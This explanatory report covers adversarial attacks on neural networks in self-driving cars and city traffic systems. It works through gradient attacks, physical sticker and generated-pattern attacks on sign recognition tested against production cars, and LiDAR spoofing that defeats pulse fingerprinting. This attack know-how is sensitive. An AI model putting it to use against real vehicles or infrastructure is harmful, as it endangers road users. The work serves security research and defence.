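# Security of deep neural networks in self-driving perception and smart-city data systems

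## How do cars and cities use neural networks, and how can these be deceived?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on parameters, often millions of them. A training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to those answers. Self-driving cars use such networks to find vehicles, people and signs in sensor data. Cities use them to forecast traffic, time signals and flag odd behaviour among connected devices.

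Security research on these systems assumes that someone may want the network to fail. This concern predates deep learning. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam email to get it past another. In 2012 and 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the first attacks that exploit a model's own gradients, and from 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues did the same to deep image classifiers. Researchers have since found the weakness in most of the tasks that networks perform in a car. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, the prediction of other vehicles' paths and several more.

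### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car's software receives each frame from the front camera as a grid of numbers. A full-HD colour image has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. A detection network, such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, takes in the whole grid and outputs a short list of objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, represents each object as a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. The software usually discards objects that score below some threshold. If the score of a pedestrian at the kerb drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and falls below that threshold, the later stages of the software receive no record of the pedestrian.

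Many cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and outputs a cloud of 3D points. A second network turns this cloud into 3D boxes, again with scores. Radar also measures distance and speed, and it works better in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution. Sensor fusion combines these into one estimate of the surroundings, and a tracker links detections from successive frames into objects with a position and velocity.

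The perception stage passes the tracked objects to the planning stage, which also takes in a map and the car's position, estimated from GPS and motion sensors. The planning stage predicts where other road users will go and outputs a path and a speed. The control stage turns these into commands for steering, acceleration and braking.

Khan and colleagues stress that each module in this chain relies on the previous module's output being correct. In the design they describe, the planner works from the list of objects and has no image to check it against. If the list leaves out a pedestrian, the planner computes a path that would be sensible if the pedestrian were not there.

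### From a road sensor to a traffic light

A city's data chain covers a larger area than a car's and runs more slowly. It often begins with an inductive loop, a coil of wire under the asphalt that responds to the metal of a passing vehicle. For each time interval, a roadside unit uses those responses to calculate how many vehicles passed, what share of the time one was over the loop, and perhaps an estimated speed. It sends these figures over a network to a traffic management centre. The centre also receives vehicle counts that a neural detection network has produced from roadside camera images, and V2I reports, which are messages from vehicles to roadside infrastructure about, for example, their position or a queue.

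At the centre, a forecasting network takes in recent readings from many sensors. Research designs commonly treat the sensors as points on a graph and the roads between them as links, so that congestion at one point affects the forecast for the next. With 200 sensors and twelve five-minute readings from each, the input is 2,400 numbers covering the past hour. The network forecasts the same quantities for the next hour. A signal controller, which may itself be a neural network, uses forecasts or current queue lengths to determine which approach gets the green light next and for how long.

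When traffic lights change, drivers respond, and the effects appear in the next set of readings. An error can therefore reinforce itself. If the system detects a false queue on one approach, it takes green time from the others, where real queues begin to grow.

Cities also use neural networks to monitor traffic between connected devices, such as water meters or cameras. The network takes in records of this traffic and outputs an alarm when the pattern looks abnormal. To deceive it, an attacker must do something harmful while keeping the records looking normal.

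An attacker can enter the two chains at different places. A car's camera records a public street, where anyone can alter the scene, but the alteration has to remain effective despite distance, angle and weather when the camera captures it. A city sensor's reading is mostly stored and sent as data through cabinets, radio links and servers, and an attacker who breaks into one of these can change the number directly. However, neighbouring sensors measure much of the same traffic, so a reading that differs from all of theirs may stand out.

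### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong output. To state this exactly, let $x$ be the input, $y$ the correct answer and $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$. The loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ is a number that is small when the output is right and grows as the output goes wrong. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by changing $x$:

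$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, which limits the size of that change. The subscript $p$ sets how that size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the budget caps the change to any single input value, so the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. With $p=2$, it caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$. With $p=0$ (strictly a count, not a norm), it caps the number of values that change, which suits attacks such as a sticker on a sign or a few compromised road sensors.

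The budget limits how much an attacker can change the image, so that the correct answer stays the same even if the network's output changes. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of something else, and a different output would be correct.

The attack above is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong output $y_t$ and minimizes the loss with respect to $y_t$. The two main attacks against a detector are hiding attacks, which make it miss a real object, and appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that is not there. A traffic forecaster does not output classes, so the loss is the gap between the forecast and the real traffic. The attacker either widens this gap or pushes the forecast in a chosen direction.

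Why would a small budget be enough? The simplest possible model shows it. Let the score be a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with weight 0.01, and let the attacker change each input by at most 0.1. Changing one input moves the score by 0.001, which is nothing. Changing all of them in the same direction moves it by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.0.$$

Suppose the model reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero, and a sign scores 0.6. Lowering every input by 0.1 reduces the score to −0.4, so the model no longer reports a stop sign. If some of the weights were negative, the attacker would raise the corresponding inputs instead and get the same score.

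If random noise instead moves each input up or down by 0.1, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.001 \approx 0.03$. To wipe out a score of 0.6, the noise would have to land about nineteen standard deviations from its mean, which practically never happens. Changes of the same size therefore have about thirty times the effect when someone chooses their directions. This ratio grows with the number of inputs, which is in the millions for a camera frame, because the aligned sum grows in proportion to that number and the random sum only with its square root.

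### Climbing the loss step by step

Real networks are not weighted sums. Close to any particular input, though, they behave roughly like one, and Yan and Yin derive the standard attacks from that approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{T}\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ contains, for each input, the rate at which the loss rises as that input rises. These rates play the same role as the weights in the example. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move each one by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this single-step method, called the fast gradient sign method.

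A single large step can miss, because the approximation gets worse with distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network forwards and compute the loss.
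3. Run the calculation backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each input. Training uses the same machinery to get gradients with respect to the parameters.
4. Move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project, which is the $\Pi$ in the formula: pull any input that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep pixel values within the range a real image can have.
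6. Repeat until the output is wrong or the steps run out.

One pixel is enough to see the projection at work. With a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.04, a pixel whose gradient stays positive moves to +0.04 and then +0.08. The third step would take it to +0.12, so the projection returns it to +0.10. If the gradient then changes sign, because the other pixels have moved in the meantime, the next step brings it down to +0.06. (The word "descent" in the name is a leftover from optimisation, where one usually minimises. The attack climbs.)

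Yan and Yin describe PGD as the de facto effective gradient-based attack. Defenders use it too, since adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs of this kind. When PGD finds a wrong output within the perturbation budget, it proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can check it. A failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because PGD may have stalled at a local maximum of the loss when another starting point would have succeeded.

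### What an attacker knows, reaches and wants

PGD uses the gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's parameters, which only a white-box attacker knows. Yan and Yin classify black-box attacks by what the model returns to the attacker. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a final decision, the attacker has to search for the boundary between two answers, which takes longer.

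The remaining option is to build or download a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. This is probably the realistic option for someone on the street, who cannot test thousands of images on a passing robotaxi. Someone who buys a car and takes its computer apart is in a much better position. An attacker targeting a city's forecasting model has an intermediate level of access, because part of the model's output may reach the public as travel times on a sign or in an app.

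Knowing how a network works is of little use to an attacker who cannot alter its input. Yan and Yin tabulate fifty attack methods from roughly a decade of research and mark only two of them as physical attacks. The rest assume that the attacker can set pixel values exactly. On a street, the attacker has to work with paint, paper and light, and a slight rotation or change in lighting can stop a carefully computed pattern from working. Attacks on cars therefore use altered objects, such as a sticker on a sign, or sensor spoofing, which feeds a sensor false physical signals so that it records something that isn't there or misses something that is. Khan and colleagues count limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the research on cars.

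In city systems, an attacker's reach depends mostly on how many sensors they control. If the earlier forecaster with 2,400 inputs has the weights of the linear example, an attacker who shifts every reading by 0.1 moves the output by 2.4. An attacker who controls ten of the 200 sensors can shift only 120 readings, which moves the output by 0.12. A published attack that assumes access to every sensor may therefore be mathematically correct but not match any real attacker.

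Attackers' goals also vary. One may want a particular car to brake, another may want a whole fleet to stall, and a third may want green lights on the way to work. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, objected that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down without using machine learning. This is a fair objection to many sign experiments. It is weaker when the altered object still looks normal to anyone who could report it, and it doesn't apply when the attacker wants to hide a pedestrian or a parked lorry, which can't be taken down like a sign.

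The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which target a finished model through the inputs it receives in use. Poisoning attacks happen earlier and corrupt the data or updates used to train a model. They can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For a camera-based neural network, evasion usually requires access to the street, while poisoning requires access to the training pipeline. In a city's data system, the same access can allow both. If an operator retrains its forecaster on last month's readings, a false reading that misled the forecaster in May also becomes training data for the June model.

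The importance of an attack result depends on whether the attack changes only a network's output (model-level success) or also changes what the whole car or city service does (system-level success). A detector may miss a pedestrian for one frame, but the car still slows as it should because its tracker keeps track of the pedestrian until the next detection. Similarly, a traffic forecast for a road may be badly wrong without affecting the road's signals, because they run on a fixed timetable.

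Self-driving cars can also rely on people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the remote staff of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. This help might rescue a car from a neural network's wrong output, but an attacker could also cause disruption without a crash by making cars stop at a busy junction and wait for assistance.

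### What is on the road in 2026

Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, the company operates in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that it was making more than half a million trips a week by November 2026. Its fleet is small for that volume, at roughly 4,000 cars. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to expand the fleet fivefold within 14 months.

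In China, Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an article on Baidu's quarterly results, that the service drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total by 31 October. These figures may include distance covered with a safety driver on board, so the total is not directly comparable with Waymo's.

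Networked city sensors are harder to count because loops, cameras and meters belong to different road authorities, utilities and contractors. A count would also be a poor measure of exposure, because ten sensors that feed a live signal controller matter more than ten thousand that feed an archive.

The number of different neural networks on the road may matter more for the security of cars than the number of vehicles, which is far larger. After Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, the company filed a software recall that covered 3,871 vehicles, close to its whole fleet. Cars that run the same software share its mistakes, so an attack that works on one does not need to transfer to a different network to work on the next.

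### Why a low crash rate does not measure security

Driverless cars do well by the usual measure, crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. Its July 2026 report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hubbard reports a higher rate for California, 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, but the state regulator counts any contact, however minor.

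The IIHS result appears sound as a statement about safety, but it is an average over the conditions the cars happened to meet, and it varies with them. It ranged from 76% below human drivers in Phoenix to 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its findings to the driverless vehicles and operations it examined.

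In the notation used earlier, a crash rate estimates something like the first of these two quantities, and security depends on the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

$D$ represents ordinary traffic, where difficulties arise more or less at random. An adversary picks the worst change available and can also choose the place and time, so even the second expression favors the defender. In the linear model, random noise would almost never have hidden the stop sign, but a deliberate change of the same size hid it on the first attempt. If nobody attacked a car during those 50 million miles, the crash rate is compatible with almost any level of security.

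Self-driving cars can fail without an attacker, as the freeway incidents of November 2026 showed. On 5 November, Popa reports, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions despite corrections made after the May incidents.

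Waymo said that the US 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions, so a collision rate would not include them. But three cars failed in the same way at the same spot, and the failure came back after a repair. Averages hide conditions that are rare in ordinary driving but reliably cause failures when they do occur, and an adversary looks for such conditions.

Nobody has yet found a measure of security comparable to crashes per million miles. Accidents have a rate because ordinary conditions recur with some regularity, but attacks can go from none to many in the week after someone publishes a method. Researchers report other quantities, such as the smallest attack budget that makes a model fail or the share of attempts that change its output. These results depend on what the testers assumed about the attacker's knowledge and access, and most cover only the model. A good score may also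 mean only that the testers did not search very hard for attacks. Researchers still don't know how to turn such results into a figure for a whole car or traffic system that a regulator could compare with the 68%.

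## Can a sticker on a road sign fool a car on the market?

The best-known physical attack on sign recognition uses a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described the method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which most drivers ignore, and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A network they had trained on US road signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

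These high numbers came from an easy target. The team attacked a small classifier with 17 possible answers, knew all its parameters, and cropped every image to the sign by hand before the network processed it. With a looser, partly random crop, the network gave the intended wrong answer only about 70% of the time. The experiment used the car only to carry the smartphone that filmed the sign.

### How a printed pattern survives the street

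To keep a pattern working as the camera moves, RP2 starts from many images of the same sign, at different distances and angles and in different light, and searches for a single pattern that works on average across all of them. With the change $\delta$ and the attacker's chosen answer $y_t$ as before, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

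The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones that confines the change to the stickered area, because an attacker can alter the sign but not the sky behind it. The first term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to every colour on a list of printable ones, so a colour on the list adds nothing to the penalty.

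The last term is the most important. It averages the loss over all the images, as the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ indicates. Here $x_i$ is one of the images, and $T_i$ turns, shrinks or tilts the pattern to match how it would appear on the sign in that image. Suppose pattern A has a loss of 0.1 in a frontal close-up but 2.5 from far away and 2.5 from the side, while pattern B has losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. An attacker who optimises for the close-up picks A. Averaged over the three views, A has a loss of 1.7 and B has a loss of 0.7, so RP2 would pick B. The pattern also has to be plainly visible, because a camera some distance away can't record the tiny changes that suffice in a digital attack.

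Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging, which they called Expectation over Transformation, using computer-generated variations. Eykholt and colleagues added real photographs because simulated variations can miss physical effects. For example, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which tests an infrared display in front of road signs, reports that reflections and the camera's white balancing made the red of a real stop sign differ from the simulated red.

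### From classifiers to detectors

In a car, nobody crops the camera image to the sign, so a detector has to find the sign first. In 2017 this seemed to offer some protection. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the RP2 signs did not fool two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that a pattern that could fool them would have to survive changes of scale, angle and light, and small shifts in the box the detector draws around the sign.

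The protection lasted less than a year, until *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. This detector divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the pattern must keep every box's stop-sign score below the detection threshold, so the new loss is the highest of these scores. The team also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because their early patterns had failed when the sign was elsewhere in the image. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 146 of 230 frames, or 63.5%. Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation, missed the sign in only 18.9% of frames.

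*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range to 25 metres with an attack that later papers call SIB. Its hiding version disturbs the network's intermediate layers as well as its final output, and is optimised with the sign against backgrounds where such signs usually stand. The realistic backgrounds alone raised the hiding rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53% of frames. For appearing attacks, SIB nests one pattern for close range inside another for long range. Hiding worked better from far away (89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, 70% at 10 to 15) because a detector gets a clearer view of the sign as it approaches. Appearing attacks worked better at short range.

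In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) added blur and low resolution to the simulated conditions, because a car's camera shakes and a distant sign covers few pixels. Their attack, FTE, also fooled the sign recognition of one new production car from 2021, whose model they do not name. Yan and Yin's list of physical attacks includes more than a dozen other successors to RP2. Some use shadows, laser light or a sticker on the camera instead of a pattern on the sign.

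### The first test on a production car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested a commercial system three years before FTE, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They worked at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, but they knew nothing about the car's software. They therefore computed altered speed-limit signs using their own classifiers and relied on transfer. They at first estimated that fewer than 5% of the signs would fool the car.

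To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the team showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed the screen from various positions and ran the photographs through a classifier that had not been used to make the signs. About 100 candidates fooled the classifier from more than 90% of the positions. The team picked a smaller set of these by eye, printed them at full size and put them up on a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign recognition, and they did so on almost every lap.

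That 40% is a share of the signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so it is a poor estimate of how often an arbitrary pattern transfers. The attack is still a threat, because an attacker can also select signs. The figure also depends on how the team defined success. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored a sign altogether, although a hiding attack would aim for that result.

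### Thirty combinations on four cars

The Morgulis and Jia teams each tested their own attack on a single car. Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a less common kind of test for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium. They tried three attacks published by other researchers (RP2 in its detector version, SIB and FTE) on four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024. They computed the attack patterns on two surrogate models, then drove the cars past the patterns three times for each combination.

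Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed and the other two worked in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The 6.67% average therefore describes the risk poorly. Nearly all the patterns failed, two worked every time on the car in question, and none had a success rate near the average. These are bad odds for someone who wants to attack any car that comes along. But someone who can buy or rent the target model could try patterns until one works, as the Harman team did with its television, and would then have a far better than 6.67% chance of success.

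The attacks probably did so much worse than in the original papers partly because the patterns fitted their surrogate models too closely. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, later pasted SIB's appearing pattern into 1,000 simulated scenes. YOLO v3, the detector for which the pattern was computed, detected a stop sign in 98.6% of them. On seven other public detectors, the rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. Since the pattern rarely worked on other public detectors, there is little reason to expect it to work on a carmaker's own.

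With only three runs per combination, the result for any single car and pattern is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, a pattern that works all three times could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails all three times could have a rate as high as 63%. The overall finding is firmer, since bad luck can hardly explain 28 failures.

The cars also passed the signs at only 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 25 metres, compared with less than two seconds at 30 mph, so its camera records about six times as many frames of the sign. The extra frames could help either the attacker or the car, depending on what the software does with a sign after detecting it.

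### Why a car's memory favours false signs

In three of the four cars, Wang and colleagues found a design that they call spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign until the car has passed it, even if the detector misses it in later frames. This is sensible in ordinary traffic. Signs don't move, and a lorry may block the view of one for a second or two. (The car's tracker does much the same for vehicles and people.)

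For an attacker, the memory changes the odds considerably. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack works at a single detection moment, and let there be $n$ such moments as the car approaches. A hiding attack has to work at every moment, because one detection is enough to put the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to work only once. If the moments are independent,

$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^{\,n} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

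If $n = 10$, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at any one moment succeeds on $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of approaches, while an appearing attack with only a 10% chance succeeds on $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

| Success at one moment | Hiding over ten moments | Appearing over ten moments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

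By this arithmetic, testing at 5 mph made hiding attacks less likely to succeed and appearing attacks more likely to, at least in the three cars with a memory. If a car gets ten detection moments at 30 mph, it gets sixty at 5 mph, and the 90% hiding attack's chance of success drops from 35% to about 0.2%. A hiding pattern that failed at 5 mph might do better at normal street speeds.

Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because successive frames look alike and a pattern that works in one probably works in the next. In the extreme case, the attack either succeeds at all ten moments or fails at all ten. The 90% hiding attack then works on 90% of approaches and the 10% appearing attack on 10%, as if the car had no memory. Real approaches probably fall between this case and full independence. The value of $p$ also changes during the approach, as the SIB results at different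 distances show.

The software may also require more than one detection before it accepts a sign. If it needs two detections in ten moments, and the moments are again independent, the hiding attack's chance of success rises from 35% to 74% and the appearing attack's falls from 65% to 26%. This design choice, which the car's buyer can't look up, can therefore reverse which attack is more dangerous.

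Most earlier papers scored an attack by the share of video frames in which it worked. Wang and colleagues propose two system-level metrics that take the memory into account, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. The two ways of scoring can give very different results. In the earlier outdoor test of RP2 on YOLO v2, the stickers hid the sign in 63.5% of frames. But the detector found the sign in the other 84 frames, and in a car with spatial memorisation, any one of these could have been enough to make the attack fail.

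A hiding attack needs to last only until the car is too close to brake in time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stop sign detected 10 metres away may already be too close, and the RP2 recording began at 30 feet, or about 9 metres. Some of the 84 detections might therefore have come too late to help.

Ma and colleagues describe an attack that could succeed more often against the whole system than against the detector alone. At night, YOLO v5 detected a stop sign in their pattern in only 47.8% of frames. They argue that spatial memorisation could raise the system-level success rate to 100%, since the car would keep the false sign in memory after a single detection.

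### Newer patterns and newer cars

The pattern in that night test comes from DiffSign, an appearing attack that Ma and colleagues published in November 2025. RP2, SIB and FTE adjust individual pixels, but DiffSign uses a text-to-image generator. It steers the generator towards pictures that a surrogate detector identifies as a particular sign, and away from features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". The results look like street art or a logo.

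They also transfer much better. In the simulated scenes where SIB averaged 17.0% across eight detectors, DiffSign averaged 82.7%, though it reached only 42% against one of them, DETR.

Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars of different brands past printed DiffSign patterns, ten times for each scenario, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side. After each run, they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. A false 5 km/h speed limit or a false "children crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

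This is the strongest published evidence here that an attack can fool cars on the market. It is compatible with the 6.67% of the year before because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues measured how well three older methods carried over to cars that the methods' inventors had never seen. DiffSign's team built its method to transfer and tested only appearing attacks, which spatial memorisation helps. The team drove on a sunny afternoon and recorded a symbol on a display. Whether a car would brake for that symbol depends on the planning software and on how much control the driver has handed over. None of these teams tested a robotaxi.

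People also noticed the pattern. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one, so most people would not obey it. Only 41% thought a DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life, and only 12% thought so of an SIB image. A passer-by might well find a DiffSign poster odd but perhaps would not report it.

Other recent work makes the attacks easier to deploy or harder to notice, but does not test them on production cars. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for plain black or white stickers that work on many different road signs, so an attacker would not need to compute a new pattern for each. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with a red camellia that hides a stop-sign pattern, and the attack works only when several of them walk together in a coordinated way. The target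 cars are simulated in CARLA, a driving simulator. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* used real signs at distances of 5 to 20 metres, but the networks classifying them were research models.

### Testing a product from the outside

Researchers testing a production car mostly see just a symbol on a screen, whereas a public detector lets them read its score for every box in every frame. Ma and colleagues had someone in the back seat watch the dashboard. Morgulis and colleagues recorded the messages on the car's internal network, which was better, but they still could not find out why some signs froze the system. If no sign appears on the display, the driver cannot tell whether the detector missed it, the software was waiting for another detection, or a speed limit stored in a map overrode the camera.

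Collecting data is slow, too. The Harman team could not put the real car in front of its television, because the car's sign recognition worked only while the car was moving. Every data point requires a drive, and spatial memorisation adds a second one to clear the memory. To show at 95% confidence that a pattern works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 300 times in a row. For the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried, that would take about 9,000 runs, and a software update could make the results obsolete before testing was finished.

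Other researchers can't easily check the results either. To disclose the weakness responsibly, Ma and colleagues obscured anything in their photographs that might identify the brands. This protects drivers while the manufacturers work on a fix, but it also prevents others from repeating the test on the same cars.

Even unlimited test drives would not show how often a pattern fools the detector at any one moment. Suppose an appearing attack works on 65% of passes. If moments are independent, the detector could have ten chances to be fooled on each pass, with a probability of 10% each, five chances at 19%, or a single chance at 65%. With ten chances, a manufacturer could remove most of the problem by requiring several detections before the software accepts a sign, but with only one, it would need a better detector. Manufacturers could find out which case applies by replaying recorded attacks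 through their own software, frame by frame. Outside researchers have no comparable method, and it is still an open problem how they could establish the robustness of a closed, frequently updated system from the few yes-or-no results of a test drive.

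## Can a car's sensors be fed false signals?

Sensor spoofing uses light or heat to make a car's sensors record false data. This differs from an attack with a patterned sign, where the camera records the pattern correctly but the network misreads it.

### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR's infrared pulses travel at the speed of light, $c$. For a reflection that arrives a time $\Delta t$ after the pulse leaves the sensor, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, give the distance to the reflecting surface as

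$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. A pulse returns from a car 20 metres away after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds shifts the measured distance by 1.5 metres.

A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own reflected light from another laser's light at the same wavelength. Most surfaces scatter light in all directions, so reflections are weak, and a laser aimed straight at the sensor can easily outshine them. The LiDAR then calculates distance from the arrival time of the foreign pulse.

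### Adding points and removing them

An injection attack, the LiDAR version of an appearing attack, adds points where there is no object. It depends on precise timing. To make a wall appear 20 metres away, the attacker must get a pulse to the LiDAR 133 nanoseconds after it fires in that direction, which requires knowing the LiDAR's scan order and its current position in the scan. Recording a pulse and sending it back is simpler, but the delay means the false object can only appear farther away than the attacker.

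Removal attacks hide real objects, and some don't require precise timing. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025) describes one that floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses. The sensor's distance readings in the direction of the pulses become more or less random. This scatters the points that made up a pedestrian, so the detector no longer finds the person.

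Many recent LiDARs have two features that hinder these attacks, although manufacturers introduced them to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. The first is random timing. If the firing time varies unpredictably by 100 nanoseconds, the points of an injected wall scatter over 15 metres. A flood of pulses still works, because it doesn't depend on when the LiDAR fires.

Pulse fingerprinting is a better defence against flooding. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but Sato and colleagues found that two of the LiDARs they examined send a pair of pulses for each measurement and vary the interval between them. The LiDAR apparently accepts a return only if its interval matches, within some tolerance. A flood can still match by accident. If $T_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance and $T_{\text{gap}}$ is the gap between the attacker's pulses, the chance of a match is ideally

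$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{T_{\text{tol}}}{T_{\text{gap}}}\right).$$

With a gap ten times the tolerance, one reading in ten gets through. With a gap shorter than the tolerance, they all do.

Faster pulses overheat the attacker's laser and weaken its beam. The team avoided this by firing quickly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so the laser could cool in between. In the laboratory, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted LiDARs, while the adapted version removed 96% from one and 100% from the other. A third model's fingerprinting was so weak that the ordinary flood was enough.

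### Why the fingerprints are so simple

The measurements for one of these LiDARs imply that its interval varied over a range only about five times as wide as the tolerance, so it had about five distinguishable fingerprints, compared with 10,000 possible four-digit PINs.

Sato and colleagues consider such simple authentication unavoidable. A longer fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the number of pulses at the same strength would double the laser power that reaches people's eyes. The manufacturer could instead divide the same energy among more pulses, but this would shorten the LiDAR's range. When a surface is large enough to catch the whole beam, the returned energy is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Going from two pulses to four halves the energy of each, which reduces the range to $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 71%, of its original value, for example from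 200 metres to about 141.

In return, the number of fingerprints would rise from about five to $5^3 = 125$. A slow flood would then match by accident much less often, but a flood whose gaps are shorter than the tolerance would still match any interval. A narrower tolerance would help more, though it would require more precise timing.

### The test at 60 km/h

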